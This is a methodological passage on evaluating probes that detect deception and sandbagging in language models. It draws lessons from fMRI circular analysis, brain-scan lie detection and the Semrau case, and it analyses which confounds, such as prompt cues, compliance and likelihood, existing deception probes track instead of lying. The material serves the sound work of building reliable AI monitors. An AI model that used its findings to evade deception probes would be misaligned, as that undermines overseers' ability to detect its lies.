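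| Examples used to choose the features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of them | 91% |
| Training examples only | 45–56% |

The cause is the same as when Rosenblatt and colleagues chose brain connections using everyone's data. If half of the examples are for training, a feature that is 0.3 higher for class A in that half and 0.3 lower in the test half has no overall difference, so it is discarded. A feature that happens to be 0.3 higher in both halves is kept. The selection doesn't have to be strict to have this effect. With 80 examples per class, about 53% of pure-noise features differ between the classes by more than 0.10 in either direction.

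Kriegeskorte and colleagues found the same problem in a real experiment. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to choose voxels in the inferior temporal cortex that responded differently to any two conditions. They split the scans only after choosing the voxels, using odd-numbered runs for training and even-numbered runs for testing.

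| What the classifier had to identify | Voxels chosen with all the scans | Voxels chosen without the test scans |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Above 90% | About 75% |
| Which judgement the person was making | Above 90% | Chance |
| Either one, from random numbers | Similarly high | Chance |

One of the two findings was real but exaggerated, and the other disappeared. A reader could not have distinguished them using only the first column.

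Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 (14%) gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular analysis and the distortion may be small.

### The dispute over brain–personality correlations

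*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) pointed out that these studies often reported correlations above 0.8, which is higher than the noise in their measurements should allow. If a personality scale has a reliability of 0.8 and a brain measurement 0.7, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which the paper gives as 0.74, even if the underlying quantities are perfectly correlated.

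Vul and colleagues found 55 articles with correlations of this kind and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had correlated the personality score with every voxel separately, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those same voxels. In a simulation with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of noise, this procedure produced a correlation of about 0.8. Vul and colleagues also applied it to 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a spurious correlation of −0.87 between the prices of a set of them and temperatures at a weather station in Alaska.

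The criticised researchers accepted that such correlations are biased upwards, but disputed how much this mattered. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that searching the whole brain is a valid way to find regions with a reliable correlation, and that the reported figures merely described what the search had found. They estimated the bias at about 0.12 and called it modest. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, also thought the criticism overstated and worried that it cast suspicion on sound statistical tests. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds, which only very large correlations can pass.

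In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues answered that researchers had treated the figures as more than descriptions. One paper had used a circular correlation to argue that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a trait, while a questionnaire explained 16%. They rejected 0.12 as an estimate of the bias, because the bias varies between studies with the sample size, the threshold and the unknown true correlation. The only reanalysis they knew of had reduced a correlation from about 0.81 to 0.56, which halves the share of variation explained. This is one case, but it is more direct evidence than a comparison of averages across different studies.

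Both sides were partly right, and their distinction between detecting a signal and estimating its size applies to probes too. A permutation test that repeats the search over layers can validly show that some layer carries a signal, even if the AUROC reported for the best layer is too high. If the true AUROC is 0.80 at all 80 layers, the layers' errors are independent, and there are 100 test examples per class, the best layer will score about 0.87.

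Circular selection can also create a false contrast. In a study of jealousy that Vul and colleagues discuss, activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked the location because of its correlation in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. A probe study would make the same mistake if it chose the layer where its probe best detects sandbagging and then reported that sandbagging is easier to detect than lying at that layer. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to two conditions, but chose the region's voxels with a comparison that favoured one condition. The difference between conditions was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations.

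### The same choices in a probe study

| Choice | Circular way to make it |
|---|---|
| Layer | Keep the one with the best test score |
| Token position | Read the end-of-answer marker because it separates the test answers best |
| Averaging rule | Switch from the mean over tokens to the maximum after comparing test scores |
| Sign | Reverse a probe that scores 0.3 and report 0.7 |
| Threshold | Use the cut-off with the highest test accuracy |
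| Training prompt | Reword the honest and deceptive instructions until the test score rises |
| Exclusions | Drop ambiguous answers after seeing which ones the probe got wrong |

Researchers can easily exclude answers in good faith after seeing how the probe classified them. Suppose a useless probe classifies 20 of 40 answers correctly. The researcher rereads the 20 errors and removes ten as too ambiguous to count. The probe now has 20 right out of 30, or 67%, which passes the 5% binomial test. If the researcher had reread the correctly classified answers just as sceptically, they would have removed about ten of those too, leaving about 10 right out of 20.

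Brain researchers have the same problem. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early EEG paper that openly reported choosing its time windows after inspecting the differences between conditions. More often, according to the catalogue, researchers alternate between looking at the data and testing them for months, until they lose track of which came first.

The choices also differ in how much they can change a score. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with many combinations of settings and calculated how much of the variation in evaluation scores each setting explained. The pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training explained 71.0%, the layer 5.8%, the set of facts 4.5% and the choice of tokens 0.3%. Trying 20 instruction pairs with one layer may therefore raise the best score much more than trying 80 layers with one pair.

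Differences that large are probably not luck, so picking the best instructions may produce a probe that really is better on that kind of test. But if the builder used the evaluation sets to choose the instructions, it is circular to cite the score as evidence of how the probe would do on deception the builder had not seen.

Selection that ignores the labels is usually safe, but not always. Suppose a researcher has 500 honest and 10 deceptive answers and keeps the activations with the highest average of the two class means. The mean of ten answers is much noisier than the mean of 500, so the selection favours activations that happened to be high in the deceptive answers. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn of this bias in unbalanced experiments. Averaging over all 510 answers avoids it if the noise is equal in both classes, because each class is then weighted by its number of answers.

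### The best of 80 layers

Suppose a researcher tests 80 useless probes, one per layer, on the same 20 deceptive and 20 honest answers. Each probe's AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer should score about 0.5 + 2.43 × 0.092, or 0.72.

| Examples per class | Best of 10 | Best of 80 | Best of 400 |
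|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The last column corresponds to trying five token positions at each of 80 layers. A larger test set helps much more than a narrower search. With 500 examples per class, 400 attempts add only 0.05.

Real layers are not independent, because neighbouring ones have similar activations. If every pair of layers has scores with correlation $\rho$, the expected best score is approximately

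$$0.5 + \sigma\, m_k \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one layer's score and $m_k$ is the expected highest of $k$ independent standard normal draws (2.43 for 80 layers). With 20 examples per class, the best of 80 layers falls from 0.72 to 0.66 if the correlation is 0.5, and to 0.57 if it is 0.9. The shared part of the luck raises or lowers all the scores together, so choosing among layers can't exploit it. It remains in the result as ordinary sampling error, however.

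Researchers rarely know the correlations between layers' scores, which differ from pair to pair, but a permutation test accounts for them if it repeats the search over all the layers each time it shuffles the labels. If the best of 80 independent layers scores 0.72, about half of these shuffles will produce a best score at least that high, compared with fewer than 1% if the researcher tests only the winning layer after each shuffle.

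The shuffles must also repeat any choice of sign. Reversing a useless probe when it scores below 0.5 raises its expected AUROC to 0.57 with 20 examples per class, even at a single layer. Choices that can't be automated need separate data, because nobody can reread the ambiguous answers afresh for each of 999 shuffles.

### Two layers picked with role-play data

von Klinski and colleagues documented their layer choices unusually well. They held back part of each rebuilt probe's training data for validation and chose the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. This usually gave a layer near the middle of the network. For two probes from the Apollo study it gave layers 4 and 5. One of these, called RepE, learns from true facts that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The other compares the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

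The rule may have picked such an early layer for RepE because RepE's training data are too easy. The instruction reveals the label, so many layers may separate the validation examples perfectly, and the rule takes the earliest of these. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore chose new layers for both probes, 22 and 36, based on performance on a different dataset, deceptive role-play scenarios by Pacchiardi and colleagues.

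The change made a large difference to RepE, whose AUROC on the persona data was 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22. When true and false answers both appeared under the persona's prompt, its AUROC was below 0.5 at both layers.

This isn't double dipping, because the role-play scenarios were not the test data, so luck in the test answers could not influence the choice. But the scenarios resemble the test, which also consists of role-play. The score of 0.862 therefore shows the probe's performance with a layer tuned for role-play, and citing it as transfer from simple instructions to an entirely new situation would be misleading. Von Klinski and colleagues say they meant to give these probes an advantage. They conclude that earlier probes are unreliable, so any bias works against their conclusion. They also published the scores for layers 4 and 5.

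The same choice could become circular in someone else's study. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses 54 examples based on Pacchiardi and colleagues' scenarios as a final test. If another researcher adopted layers 22 and 36 and then ran that test, they would be evaluating those layers on scenarios used in selecting them. Bajwa and Poesio avoid this for their own probes by choosing the layer through cross-validation within the training data.

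### Separating the choice from the test

Cross-validation can both choose a layer and estimate how well the probe works, but the two jobs need separate loops. If a researcher runs ordinary cross-validation at 80 layers and reports the highest average, the test folds have chosen the layer. Kriegeskorte and colleagues say that the selection must start afresh in every fold, and nested cross-validation does this. Suppose there are 200 answers from 50 scenarios, four per scenario:

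1. Divide the scenarios into five outer folds and set one aside, with its 40 answers.
2. Divide the other 40 scenarios into four inner folds, and cross-validate a probe on them at each of the 80 layers.
3. Choose the layer with the best inner score and refit the probe there on all 160 answers.
4. Score that probe on the 40 answers set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the five scores.

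The five rounds may each choose a different layer, which is acceptable because the average estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including how it chooses a layer. To get a single probe for use, the researcher runs the inner selection once more on all 200 answers. The main drawback is computing time. One pass takes 1,605 fits, so a permutation test with 999 shuffles takes about 1.6 million.

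Kassraian-Fard and colleagues used nested cross-validation on their real autism scans. Their six classifiers were 57% to 63% accurate, far below the 91% that the faulty procedure had achieved on random numbers.

Nested cross-validation accounts only for the choices the researcher has programmed into it. If the researcher sees a disappointing nested score, rewrites the training prompt and runs everything again, they are now using the outer folds for selection. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this "overfitting by observer" and cite a demonstration that it can produce better-than-chance scores on random data.

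A sealed test set prevents this if the researcher makes every decision before opening it and uses it only once. Until then, the researcher can explore the remaining data freely, including by eye. If the result is poor and the researcher changes the probe, the opened set becomes validation data and the new version needs a new test set. Brain-imaging researchers may have to recruit more people to get one, but researchers who study language models can often write new scenarios and generate more answers, so reusing an opened set is harder to justify. The sealed set also has to be large, because a single test on 40 answers gives an unbiased but very imprecise estimate.

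Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results, so that others can compare the plan with what was done. For a probe, the plan would specify each choice in the table above, or a rule for making it, and name the test data. Makin and Orban de Xivry point out that researchers can also register a plan after a first experiment and before repeating it. This suits probe research, where nobody knows the best layer of a new model in advance. A team could find that layer on one set of scenarios, register it, and then write new scenarios for the final test. Preregistration does not prevent leakage or confounds, because the registered plan can itself contain them.

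### When everyone uses the same benchmark

A research community can overfit a test set even if each team uses it only once. Suppose 80 teams each test one useless detector on the same public benchmark. The expected best score is the same as for one researcher who tries 80 layers, but readers can't tell from any single paper that there was a search. Later teams also read the earlier papers and copy whatever worked. For example, Bajwa and Poesio took their regularisation setting, which limits the size of a probe's weights, from the Apollo study and tested their probes on a role-play dataset from the same study. If the Apollo researchers had tuned the setting on that dataset, the new probes would have a slight advantage, though one setting is unlikely to matter much.

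Researchers can measure the effect in competitions with a public and a private test set. Entrants see their scores on the public set while they work, but scores on the private set determine the result. Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared the two in eight Kaggle medical-imaging competitions. In five, the typical difference between an entry's public and private scores was larger than the gap between the winner and the entries at the top 10% mark, so the order of the leading entries was mostly noise. In a sixth, which involved marking collapsed lungs on X-rays, scores were lower on the private set by more than the winner's lead. In the other two, the winner improved on its rivals by more than the noise.

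They also cite an analysis of Kaggle competitions that suggests overfitting is less of a problem when the test set has at least several thousand examples. Many deception benchmarks are much smaller. Bajwa and Poesio's two tests for deception have 54 and 742 examples, and they added the second because the first was so small.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend that competitions hold back several whole datasets instead of part of one. This would help with deception probes too, because a hidden portion of a familiar benchmark still has the prompts and scenarios that researchers designed their probes around. Von Klinski and colleagues, for instance, designed a new probe to address failures they had found in earlier ones, and it did best on the same datasets where they had found those failures. They avoided training on the persona answers, but measuring how much of the improvement carries over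 to new data would require a dataset that played no part in the design.

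## Signals that accompany deception

A probe can pass every check for luck, leakage and circular analysis and still detect something other than deception. A person who lies usually has to keep two versions of events in mind, and a language model in a deception test is often following an unusual instruction. A classifier may respond to either of these, and both also occur without deception. Researchers who tried to detect human lies with brain scans had the same problem long before probes existed, and it also arose in court.

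### Lie detection by brain scan

In 2006 two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, began offering fMRI lie detection to the public. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2013) reports that they claimed accuracies as high as 90%, compared with a supposed 70% for the polygraph. In one common kind of experiment, participants "stole" either a ring or a watch, hid it in a locker, and then, in the scanner, denied taking either, so one denial was a lie and the other was true. Accuracy in three experiments of this kind ranged from 71% to 90%.

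*fMRI and Lie Detection* (Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues, 2016), a briefing for lawyers, explains why results from lie-detection scans are hard to interpret. In one experiment, participants had handled one object and not the other, so the scanner may have detected a richer memory instead of a lie. In another, by Hakun and colleagues, the brain responded to the critical item whether or not the person was lying about it. The briefing also cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Martha Farah and colleagues, covering 23 studies, in which several brain regions tended to be more active during lies. But the same regions are involved in planning, working memory, attention and suppressing a response.

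Some confounds were much simpler. The 2005 study by Davatzikos and colleagues identified individual lies with 88% accuracy, but participants pressed different buttons to lie and to tell the truth, and they pressed one much more often than the other. The classifier could have detected the rarer movement rather than the lie.

Most of these experiments also told people when to lie. Greene and Paxton avoided this in 2009 by asking people to predict coin flips for money and, in some trials, letting them report whether they had been right. Among the participants who evidently cheated, activity in the prefrontal cortex increased when they lied. It increased even more when they admitted a loss they could have lied about, so a detector based on that activity would have scored those honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

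### The Semrau case

Lorne Semrau owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded, and he wanted to use fMRI as evidence that he had acted in good faith. The US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) describes how Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, scanned Semrau. The first scan covered the billing codes and indicated that Semrau was "not deceptive". The second covered charges for a medical test and indicated that he was "being deceptive". Laken suspected fatigue, so he shortened the questions and repeated the scan two weeks later, and the result changed to "not deceptive".

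The trial court excluded the evidence, and in 2012 an appeals court agreed. Judge Stranch (2012), in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, gave two independent grounds. The evidence did not satisfy the rule on expert testimony, because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory and Semrau's tests differed from those in the research. He was 63, for example, while the participants in Laken's studies were 18 to 50. The evidence could also be excluded under the rule against misleading evidence. It would have been little help to a jury, because Laken could say only that Semrau was truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true.

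Laken cited accuracies of 86% to 97%, but conceded that one of his own studies had reached only 71%. He also testified that the method had "a huge false positive problem", and that one study had recognised only 6% of truthful people as truthful. In his report, he used this figure to dismiss the second scan, arguing that a "deceptive" result for someone who claims to be truthful is right only 6% of the time. A statistician for the prosecution called this mathematically wrong. If half of the people tested are lying, and the test flags every liar and 94% of truthful people, 52% of those it flags are liars. A "deceptive" result would then raise the probability that someone is lying only from 50% to 52%, which makes it very weak evidence of lying but not evidence of honesty.

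Stranch also worried that a high false positive rate could justify retesting anyone until they passed. If a liar has a one in ten chance of passing each scan, and the scans are independent, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 27%. Retesting until someone passes is the same mistake as running several versions of a probe and reporting the one with the desired result.

The legal standing of fMRI lie detection does not seem to have improved much since. Moriarty (2026) still treats it as an example of brain imaging that has not been proven to work in the real world.

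### A matched game without lies

Researchers can find out whether a decoder detects deception or something that accompanies it by testing the decoder on a task that has the same accompanying features but no deception. Lee, Niu and colleagues did this with two games in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (2024).

In the deception game, a participant in the scanner saw two ways of dividing money with another person. Option A might give the participant $10 and the other person $7, while option B reversed the amounts. The other person couldn't see the amounts and had to choose after the participant sent a message, either "Option A will earn you more money than B" or the opposite. Recommending the selfish option meant lying. The control game had the same players, choices and payments, but the participant sent messages like "I prefer that you choose option A", which can be selfish but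 make no claim about the other person's earnings.

Participants treated the games differently, recommending the selfish option 54.6% of the time when it required a lie and 61.9% of the time when it did not. Those who lied more were not necessarily more selfish in the control game (the correlation was 0.28 and not significant).

Forty people took part, and Lee and colleagues excluded seven who made nearly the same choice every time. They trained a decoder on the deception-game scans of 32 people, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this for all 33. In one version, the decoder compared each person's average scan for lies with their average scan for truths and identified which was which. In the other, it scored each choice separately. Lee and colleagues then applied the decoder, without retraining, to selfish and generous choices in the control game.

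| Measure | Deception game | Control game |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on average scans | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| AUROC for single choices | 0.566 | 0.554 |

Neither difference between the games was significant, but with only 33 people this is weak evidence that the decoder was equally good at both. The accuracies of 78.8% and 69.7% correspond to 26 and 23 people. The p-value of 0.45 for the difference implies a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the decoder's true advantage on deception could be as large as 33 points. Two other results are more informative. The decoder's scores were significantly related to selfishness in the control game, where nobody could lie. And when Lee and colleagues mixed lies from one game with selfish choices from the other, the decoder could not tell them apart better than chance, which could not be inferred from the 78.8% alone.

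### Removing the shared signal

Although the decoder used selfishness, the scans may still have contained a signal specific to lying. Lee and colleagues tried to isolate such a signal with a method they call dual-goal tuning, which requires the decoder to predict lies in one game and fail to predict selfishness in the other.

The decoder has one weight per voxel, in a list $b$. A second list, $C$, records how strongly each voxel's activity goes with selfish choices in the control game. The correction subtracts the part of $b$ that points in the same direction as $C$:

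$$b' = b - \tau\,\frac{C \cdot b}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

For example, suppose two voxels have $b = (2, 1)$ and $C = (1, 1)$. Then $C \cdot b$ is 3 and $C \cdot C$ is 2. With $\tau = 1$, the new weights are (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1), or (0.5, −0.5). A selfish choice that raises both voxels equally no longer changes the score, but the decoder can still use any difference between them. $\tau$ controls the strength of the correction. It need not be 1, because $C$ is a noisy estimate and the aim is for the decoder to fail to detect selfishness in people it was not trained on.

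| Measure for single choices | Original decoder | After dual-goal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lies against truths | 0.566 | 0.560 |
| Correlation with selfishness in the control game | 0.084 | −0.007 |
| AUROC, lies against selfish choices without a lie | Not above chance | 0.533 |

Lee and colleagues also tried three simpler corrections. One removed the voxels that responded to selfishness, another labelled every choice in the control game as truthful and retrained the decoder, and the third regressed the control-game choices out of the data. All three reduced the confound only by making the decoder less accurate on lies, and none could separate lies from selfish choices. Removing voxels works badly if the same voxels carry both signals. Retraining on the relabelled choices can stop the decoder from classifying selfish choices as lies just by moving its threshold, so that it still scores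 them higher than generous ones.

After the correction, the left occipital pole, a visual area, no longer predicted lies well, but the superior frontal gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to deception, still did. The remaining signal is very small, however, since the whole-brain decoder separates lies from selfish choices with an AUROC of 0.533.

The correction also removes only signals that occur in the control game. A lie requires the sender to consider whether a message is true, and perhaps to worry about being thought dishonest. The control game involves less of both, so the corrected decoder may be detecting either. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest further control games that vary these processes.

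A language model could play the sender in the same two games. If a probe trained on lies in the first game also flags selfish recommendations in the second, its score in the first game is not evidence that it detects lying specifically.

### Both answers under one prompt

For language models, the closest equivalent is the persona study by von Klinski and colleagues. It uses 1,486 questions, including the Moon-landing question. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each gave a true and a false answer to every question, for a total of 8,916 responses. The 15 personas include real ones such as an astrologer, fictional ones such as a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*, and historical ones such as a medieval physician. To check that a model knew the right answer, the researchers sampled five responses to each question in its default role and dropped questions it got wrong.

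In the original data, the true and false answers follow different system prompts, so the prompt reveals the label. The shared-prompt test removes this clue by putting both answers after the persona's prompt, but this makes the true answer out of character, since a conspiracy theorist would not normally say that the landing was real. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers after the assistant's prompt, where the false answer is out of character. The table shows AUROCs on Llama for five of the earlier probes and for von Klinski and colleagues' new probe.

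| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Both under persona | Both under assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo's RepE) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Role-play scenarios (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
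| True and false statements in a chat (Marks/Bürger Lie) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

The shared-prompt test uses borrowed answers, which might confuse any probe, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the results. The test in the last column also uses one borrowed answer per question, and most probes did well on it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.328 when the true answer was out of character and 0.991 when the false one was. We would expect this pattern from a probe that responds largely to whether an answer suits its prompt.

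The failures were often worse on the Gemma models. A different version of RepE, by Zou and colleagues, fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3. The DolusChat probe was the most consistent of the earlier ones, scoring between 0.885 and 0.955 on both Gemma models, whether the prompts were separate or shared. Its training data, unlike that of most of the others, pairs honest and dishonest answers to the same system prompt, so the prompt alone could not predict the label.

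### Setting truth against its companions

Von Klinski and colleagues built three more tests to find out what the failing probes were detecting. In each test, a property that usually accompanies truth accompanies falsehood instead.

The first property is likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to an answer. In the original persona data, the honest answer was the more likely one in 83% of pairs, so treating the more likely answer as honest would detect lies well there. To reverse this, the test asks the model a series of yes-or-no questions about numbers, in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the answers so far have been wrong. By the final question, the model gives the false answer a probability close to 1.

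The second signal is agreement with a persona's belief. The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts Nora's belief but doesn't violate any instruction.

The third signal is compliance with the system prompt. The system prompt requires a number in square brackets, and the user asks for 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives the results on Llama.

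| Probe | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepE (Apollo) | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play (Apollo) | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five earlier probes in the table ranked most of the rule-breaking true answers below the rule-following false ones. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many probes track properties that merely correlated with truth in their training data, and that this at least partly explains the failures under a shared prompt.

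The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. DolusChat had the lowest compliance score of all the earlier probes but the best score under the shared prompt, where the true answer disobeys the persona. If compliance explained the failures, the probes with the worst compliance scores should have done worst under that prompt. The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.18 across the eight earlier probes, one of which appears in two versions. Obeying a rule about brackets may be too different from staying in character for one score to predict the other.

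The "did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 is an even clearer exception. It scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three tests, so it seemed free of all three confounds, yet its AUROC under the shared persona prompt was 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of other, undiscovered confounds. Perhaps a model playing a flat-earther answers "did you lie?" from the flat-earther's point of view, and so treats the true answer as the lie. The Nora test might miss this because it describes a belief about a single sum instead of asking the model to adopt an outlook. Passing confound tests therefore shows only that those confounds, in those forms, did not distort the probe's scores.

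The new probe's perfect scores on Llama are less impressive than they look, because von Klinski and colleagues trained it against these confounds. To the training statements of the Marks/Bürger Lie probe, such as which country a city is in, they added questions with system prompts that require the wrong answer. For example, the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, under a system prompt to always answer "No". The honest answer, "Yes", disobeys the prompt, and the model gives it a probability below 1%. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would get these training examples wrong.

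The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. Adding the wrong-answer questions raised the shared-prompt AUROC from 0.885 to 0.976, and the improvement was almost the same without the chemical symbols, so it did not come from covering an extra topic. But on Gemma 3, DolusChat scored higher than the new probe under the shared prompt, at 0.934 against 0.900. The new probe's scores also differed widely between personas, with 0.999 for the astrologer and only 0.693 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter. On all three models, the new probe scored lowest on a fictional persona, perhaps because the models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that they don't fully separate facts about them from facts about the real world.

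### Crossed designs

A test that always sets truth against compliance can reveal that a probe tracks compliance, but not whether it tracks truth as well. A crossed design, which combines every value of the confound with both labels, can separate the two. For the sum 7 + 6 and a rule requiring square brackets, it needs four answers instead of two. Suppose a probe gives them these honesty scores:

| | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
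|---|---|---|
| Correct | "[13]" scores 9 | "(13)" scores 4 |
| Incorrect | "[11]" scores 6 | "(11)" scores 1 |

Von Klinski and colleagues' test compares only "(13)" with "[11]". The probe gets this pair wrong, so its AUROC would be 0. But within each column the correct answer scores 3 points higher, and within each row following the rule adds 5 points. The probe therefore responds to both correctness and compliance, and more strongly to compliance. Comparing only answers that both follow the rule or both break it gives an AUROC of 1.

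The persona data already contain all four combinations of prompt and answer. A probe can't average above 0.5 AUROC across the persona's prompt and the assistant's prompt just by recognising the prompt or whether the answer suits it. On Llama, the average is 0.66 for the "did you lie?" probe, 0.63 for Apollo's RepE, 0.94 for DolusChat and 0.98 for the new probe. The first two therefore seem to retain some information about truth, although they score below 0.5 under the persona's prompt. The average can still hide a serious failure, so a report should also give the AUROC for each prompt.

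Crossing is easiest before collecting the data. Afterwards, researchers can discard examples until the confound is equally common in both classes. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions*, a brain-imaging study, used this method to rule out the direction of people's responses and the rule they were following as confounds. It repeated its decoding analysis on 100 random subsets of trials, each balanced for both, so that the result didn't depend on one lucky subset.

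Matching can discard much of the data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting people's strength from brain scans, where sex is a confound. Matching men and women on strength would remove most of the strongest and weakest people, leaving a narrower range of strength to predict. If deceptive answers are nearly always longer than honest ones, matching on length would likewise leave only unusually short lies and unusually long truths, which may not resemble the deception that a monitor has to detect.

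Adding the confound to the probe's inputs does not control for it. In ordinary regression, including sex or age as an extra variable adjusts for it, but *Confounds in neuroimaging* points out that a predictive model would use it to make better predictions. A deception probe that receives the answer's length as an input can more easily rely on length instead of detecting deception.

### Shuffling within levels of a confound

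A permutation test can control for a confound if the researcher shuffles labels only among examples with the same value of that confound. Suppose there are 50 long answers, 40 of them deceptive, and 50 short answers, 10 of them deceptive. A rule that calls only the long answers deceptive is right 80% of the time. If all 100 labels are shuffled together, the rule's accuracy averages 50%, so 80% looks highly significant. If the labels are shuffled separately within the long and short answers, there are still 40 deceptive long answers and 10 deceptive short ones. The rule then scores exactly 80% on every shuffle, and its p-value is 1. To pass this test, a probe has to do better than length alone.

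This test can't detect an effect when the confound predicts the label perfectly. In the original Moon-landing data, all the answers under one prompt have the same label, so shuffling labels within prompts changes nothing and even a perfect deception detector gets a p-value of 1. That result is correct because a probe that only detects the prompt could score just as well on those data.

For a continuous confound such as length or likelihood, researchers have to divide the examples into bands. Wide bands leave some of the confound in place, since the longer answers within a band may still be deceptive more often. Narrow bands may contain only one label, in which case they contribute nothing to the test.

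Measuring how much the confounds can predict by themselves also helps. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* had two confounds, the participants' sex and the site where they were scanned. It used the same analysis to predict alcohol misuse from brain structure, from sex and from site, and to predict sex and site from brain structure, with 1,000 permutations to test significance. A probe study could do the same with the system prompt, the answer's length and its likelihood. If length predicts deception with an AUROC of 0.85 and the activations predict length, then length is enough to explain a probe's AUROC of 0.86.

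### Regressing a confound out

Another approach is to estimate how each activation changes with the confound and subtract the estimate before fitting the probe. For an activation $h$ and a confound $c$, such as the answer's length, the cleaned activation is

$$h_{\text{clean}} = h - (\hat\beta_0 + \hat\beta_1 c)$$

where linear regression supplies $\hat\beta_0$ and $\hat\beta_1$. This keeps all the examples and can handle several confounds at once. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* removed eight from magnetic recordings of brain activity, including the number of items on a display and its brightness. But the method can go wrong in both directions.

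Regressing answer length out of the activations can remove the signal along with the confound. Suppose every deceptive answer has 120 tokens and every honest one has 60, and an activation is 6 units higher for deceptive answers whatever their length. The regression fits a slope of 0.1 units per token across the 60-token gap and subtracts the entire difference. A low score after this correction would then be no evidence against the probe. When length and deception are less strongly related, the regression removes only part of the signal.

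Estimating the slope from all the data causes a separate problem, because the subtraction makes the training and test examples offset each other. Suppose there are ten deceptive and ten honest answers, and a confound that matches the label exactly. After the regression, both classes have an average activation of 0. If the eight deceptive answers in the training set happen to average 0.1, the two in the test set must average −0.4. The probe learns that deceptive answers have slightly high activations, but the deceptive answers in the test set have low ones. This pushes the score below chance even if the activation is pure noise. The same effect may partly explain why adjusting for age, sex and head motion with everyone's data lowered the correlations in Rosenblatt and colleagues' experiment.

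Researchers can avoid this by estimating the slope from the training examples alone and using it to correct both the training and test sets. *Family lexicon*, which related brain activity to language-model representations of people and places, corrected for name length this way because the researchers could choose famous names of suitable lengths, but not the names of their participants' friends and relatives. However, a slope estimated from the training set can still absorb real signal just as easily as one estimated from all the examples.

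The correction can also leave too much of the confound behind, because a linear regression removes only a straight-line relationship. Suppose honest answers all have about 100 tokens, while half of the lies have 20 and the other half 180. An activation that measures the distance from 100 tokens separates the classes perfectly. The regression leaves this activation unchanged because it doesn't rise or fall overall with length, so the probe can still detect length.

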